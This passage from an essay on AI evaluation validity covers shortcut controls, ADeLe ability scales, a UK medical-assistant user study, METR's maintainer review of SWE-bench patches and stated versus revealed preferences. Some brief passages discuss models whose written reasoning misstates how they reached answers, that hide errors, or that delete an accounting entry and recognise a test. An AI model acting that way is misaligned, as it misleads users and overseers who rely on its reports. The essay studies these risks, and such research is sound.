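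These failures were found in models from early 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra, using its own memory features, has since achieved a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which required it to discover the rules of unfamiliar games and then play them efficiently. It might still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but it is no longer plausible that the best models are generally unable to plan.

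### Separating the explanations

A researcher who suspects a shortcut can pair each question with a control that looks similar but has a different answer, and give credit only when both are right. For the popcorn story, a model that always repeated the label or always named the contents would score zero, and guessing would score 25%. Requiring many correct answers in a row, as Kosinski did, rules out more shortcuts but also makes occasional slips look like a lack of ability, so it helps to also report accuracy on individual questions.

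In their reply to Kosinski, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend studying models the way researchers study animals, by ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one after another and building a case from several kinds of evidence. Each variant should change one cause, as Pi and colleagues' did. Lin also advises checking that a change had its intended effect. For example, after making the bag transparent, a researcher could ask the model whether Sam can see the popcorn.

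A fair comparison between models and people gives both the same instructions and practice. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when Lampinen gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

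A fair comparison between people and models sometimes requires different conditions for each. If people can look back at a shuffled alphabet, letting a model write out the letters' positions is probably fairer than making it answer at once. The right conditions also depend on the claim being tested. A model shouldn't have a Python interpreter in a test of unaided reasoning, but it could have one in a test of whether it can recognize an analogy.

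Predictions are most useful when researchers write them down before they see the answers. Otherwise, they can interpret any fall in accuracy as evidence of a shortcut and any recovery as evidence of competence. Pi and colleagues registered their main analyses in advance and said that they designed the last two versions after seeing the first results. The results from those two versions are still informative, but repeating them on new stories would make them more convincing.

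### Written reasoning and internal measurements

A model's written reasoning can suggest where it went wrong. If it writes "subtract the five smaller kiwis", the researcher can change the question's clause about smaller kiwis to "five of them were picked before lunch" and see whether the mistake disappears. The written reasoning alone is weaker evidence, because models don't always write down what led to their answers. Companies may also hide part of the reasoning. de Haan and colleagues found that GPT-5's summaries often left out most of it, so they asked the model to explain its answers afterwards. Such an explanation may be plausible without being a record of how the model reached its answer.

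The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can reveal knowledge that a required answer format hides. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, trained only to continue text, that can't answer a false-belief question in the required format. It may still assign the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one. But an ending can also be more probable because its wording is common, so comparing probabilities requires the same matched controls as scoring written answers.

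Researchers can also examine the process inside a model that produces its answers. Millière and Rathkopf consider this the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle caused a failure. The clock-arithmetic studies could show that a general method was present before test scores fully reflected it. But researchers can sometimes read information from a network that the network doesn't use. If they find a signal that seems to represent Sam's belief, they need to alter it and check that the model's prediction changes from popcorn to chocolate while its answer about what is in the bag stays the same.

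## Whether scores predict behaviour outside the test

Even a model that reaches its answers by sound reasoning may behave differently outside the test. Suppose the owner of an egg stall is thinking of using a model that scores 95% on GSM8K. The owner might want to know how often it will solve new arithmetic problems, whether it will keep the stall's accounts correctly, and whether it will admit a mistake. Each prediction needs its own evidence. Keeping accounts takes more than arithmetic, because receipts go missing and the owner forgets to mention that a customer paid late. A model that can calculate the right figure may still hide its errors.

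Psychologists often express predictive validity as a correlation between scores and later outcomes. A correlation shows whether models with higher scores do better, but not how well they do. If three models score 95%, 90% and 85% on a test and succeed at 65%, 60% and 55% of real tasks, the correlation is perfect, yet each score is 30 points too high as a prediction. Someone could use these scores to choose the best of the three models, but not to decide whether it is good enough.

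Models keep their ranking on a new task when it is harder for all of them by a similar amount. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) found this when they rebuilt the test for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell 11 to 14 points on the version that matched the original most closely, but the order of the image-recognition models changed little. On an easier version with a more lenient scoring rule, the 11 best models lost less than a point each, and none moved more than one place. Models are less likely to keep their ranking if the new task requires something the test didn't measure.

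### Predicting which new questions a model will solve

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues predict whether a model will solve a question from what the question demands. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 sets on every scale, and rated how hard each answer was to guess. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

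The researchers then gave the items to 15 models. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for example, they used items rated 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other. They fitted a curve to each model's success rates at each level and used it to estimate the level at which the model would solve half the items. The 18 estimates make up the model's ability profile. Unlike abilities in item response theory, they don't depend on which other models are in the study.

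One DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical problem requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It scored 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, whose olympiad problems typically require levels of around 4 or 5.

For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model that used an item's ratings to estimate the model's probability of solving it. They compared these programs with two others that used the text of the question. The table gives the AUROC, this time for separating items the model solved from items it failed. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

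| Basis of the prediction | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as an average of word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ratings predicted no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new question sets. Their predicted probabilities were also more accurate there, with an average error of about 4 points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Average accuracy is a weak baseline because it gives every item the same prediction, so its AUROC is always 0.5.

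Predictions on new question sets were worse for some of the strongest models. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.71 for o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that the set had too few very hard items, which would be a bigger problem for today's models. A new model also has to answer many of the questions before this method can be used to predict its results.

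The scales' names may be less trustworthy than their predictions. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models adapted versions of 13 tasks from cognitive psychology. Grouping the tasks by the mental ability they are supposed to share was not reliably better for prediction than grouping them at random. The study didn't test ADeLe, whose ratings could predict success even if a label such as "metacognition" misdescribes what makes an item hard.

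### People using models for medical decisions

ADeLe's results concern written questions. In real use, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and supplied the correct answers. Each participant read up to two scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

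Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in at most 44.2%. The controls, most of whom used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, chose the right care about as often as the model users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the controls would have.

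Information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

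Exam scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. An exam question supplies the important facts and a list of possible answers, so it can't show whether a model will ask about a missing symptom or make its advice clear.

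The MedQA scores were also largely uncorrelated with people's results, but this is weaker evidence because some scenarios had as few as six matching questions. Three models are too few to show whether exam rankings predict rankings in conversations. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when tested alone but mentioned them most often in conversations, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the order.

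Simulated users did not predict the failures either. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients always or never chose the right care, whereas real people varied. Ten runs of one model are probably more like one patient repeated ten times than like ten different people. The simulated results for naming conditions had no relationship to the real ones.

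The participants in the British study were only imagining their symptoms, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information. The result also depends on who uses the model and for what. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know better than the British participants which findings to report and which suggestions to take seriously. The students' cases also included a rare disease that none of them identified without a model, while the British scenarios described common conditions that people could look up.

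### Code that passes the tests

A software change may pass automated tests even though a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes it accepts, would reject it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 changes that five models had written as attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

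Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

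Some of the models' changes didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Test scores could therefore miss differences between models. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes because many of the additional passing changes were of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in the quality of its changes.

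METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The study covers three of the set's 12 projects and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also counted every change that failed the tests as unacceptable. A small check supported this assumption, but the gap would be narrower if faulty tests had rejected many good changes. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak, and it disappears if the analysis includes only models that led the field when they came out.

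### Stated values and actual choices

A model that can do a task well may still choose to do something else. The simplest way to predict its choices is to ask about its values, but the answers may not match its behaviour, as the questionnaires on sexism and racism showed. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. For example, a model might say that honesty matters more than kindness, then advise a user to praise a friend's bad poem.

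*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that how well a model's stated values match its choices in specific situations depends on the answer options. Earlier studies usually made models choose one of two values, even if they had no clear preference. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions filtered out weak preferences, and the remaining ones matched the models' choices much better. But when neutral answers were also available in the specific situations, many models kept choosing "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A low correlation can therefore result from the answer format and doesn't prove that a model acts against its values.

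The "revealed" preferences in this study are still answers to written scenarios, and the model's choices have no consequences. To compare a model's answers with its actions, a researcher could give it a working copy of the egg stall's accounts, arrange for it to discover its own mistake, and see whether it reports the mistake or deletes the entry. The researcher would also ask a fresh copy of the same model what it would do in that situation, and check whether the model given the accounts had recognised the test.

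Detecting rare misconduct requires many trials. If a model behaves well in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a company that uses the model a million times could see about 10,000 cases.

Choices can also be hard to predict because too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore replace the rising curve of item response theory with a hill. The probability of success is proportional to

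σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the limits of the range that works for the item, and a sets how steep the sides are. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money, and it has a slight preference for red. It may wrongly choose a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but probably not over a blue one with $200. The second item tolerates a stronger preference, so its range is wider.

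The researchers pushed models from six families towards or away from tendencies such as risk-taking. Estimates from one question set predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and abilities together predicted it better than either did alone. This is good evidence that the method can detect induced tendencies, but weaker evidence about what a model will do when nobody has pushed it.

### What question sets are still good for

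Exam questions are useful despite the medical study's results. A model that can't name a condition when given all the symptoms is unlikely to help someone who describes only half of them, so question sets can rule out weak models before a trial with people, provided the low scores don't come from a poor prompt or harness. Question sets can also show progress: in METR's study, newer models generally did better both on the tests and in maintainers' reviews, though the two measures didn't rise equally.

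Low cost is another advantage, though a smaller one for tests of agents. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. Trials with people are not always expensive in comparison. The medical study paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, but it also needed seven doctors and almost eight weeks of data collection. Much of that work would have to be repeated for every new model.

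### How to validate a score

To validate a test score, researchers first need to identify the decision it will inform. A software company, for example, might want to know whether a model's code changes will save its programmers time. If reviewing bad changes takes so long that the model saves time only when at least half of its changes are acceptable, the outcome to predict is the share that reviewers accept.

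The company then has to collect outcomes, ideally for some low-scoring models too. If it tries only models that score above 80%, it can't learn whether a model that scores 70% would have done just as well. People's choices can also distort the data. In a February 2026 update on its experiments with programmers, METR reported that more of them were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. This probably made the estimated time savings too low, since the people who benefit most may be the most likely to refuse.

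Researchers also need to test the prediction on cases they didn't use to develop it. Ge and colleagues did this for programming agents by holding back tasks, combinations of model and harness, or entire question sets. They predicted success from the abilities of the model and harness and from features of the task. The table compares the AUROC of these predictions with that of simple averages, and with an upper limit from a statistical model fitted to data that included the results.

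| What the researchers held back | Simple average | Prediction | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some SWE-bench Verified tasks | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Some combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| All of SWE-Bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.91 |
| All of GSO, a set about making programs faster | 0.64 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.91 |

The method worked best for new combinations of a familiar model and a familiar harness, and much less well for unfamiliar question sets. It can't make predictions for a model or harness that is missing from the data. Someone who saw only the result for new combinations would expect far too much of the method. All the outcomes are test results, so predicting whether maintainers will accept the code would need a separate study.

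Finally, researchers should report the prediction error in units that matter for the decision. Suppose the software company finds that for its first ten models, the acceptance rate was typically 0.8 times the test score minus 20 points. It then tries three new models:

| New model | Test score | Predicted acceptance | Actual acceptance | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 36% | 30% | 6 |
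| B | 80% | 44% | 50% | 6 |
| C | 90% | 52% | 44% | 8 |

The average error is 6.7 points. If the first ten models had an average acceptance rate of 35%, predicting 35% for every new model would give an average error of 9.7 points, so the test score helps. But it isn't accurate enough for a company that requires a 50% acceptance rate, which would wrongly adopt model C and wrongly reject model B. With only three new models, the estimate of the error is also rough, so the company should keep comparing predictions with outcomes as it tries more. It should also recheck the formula when it moves to a different kind of project, or when developers start training their models for the test.
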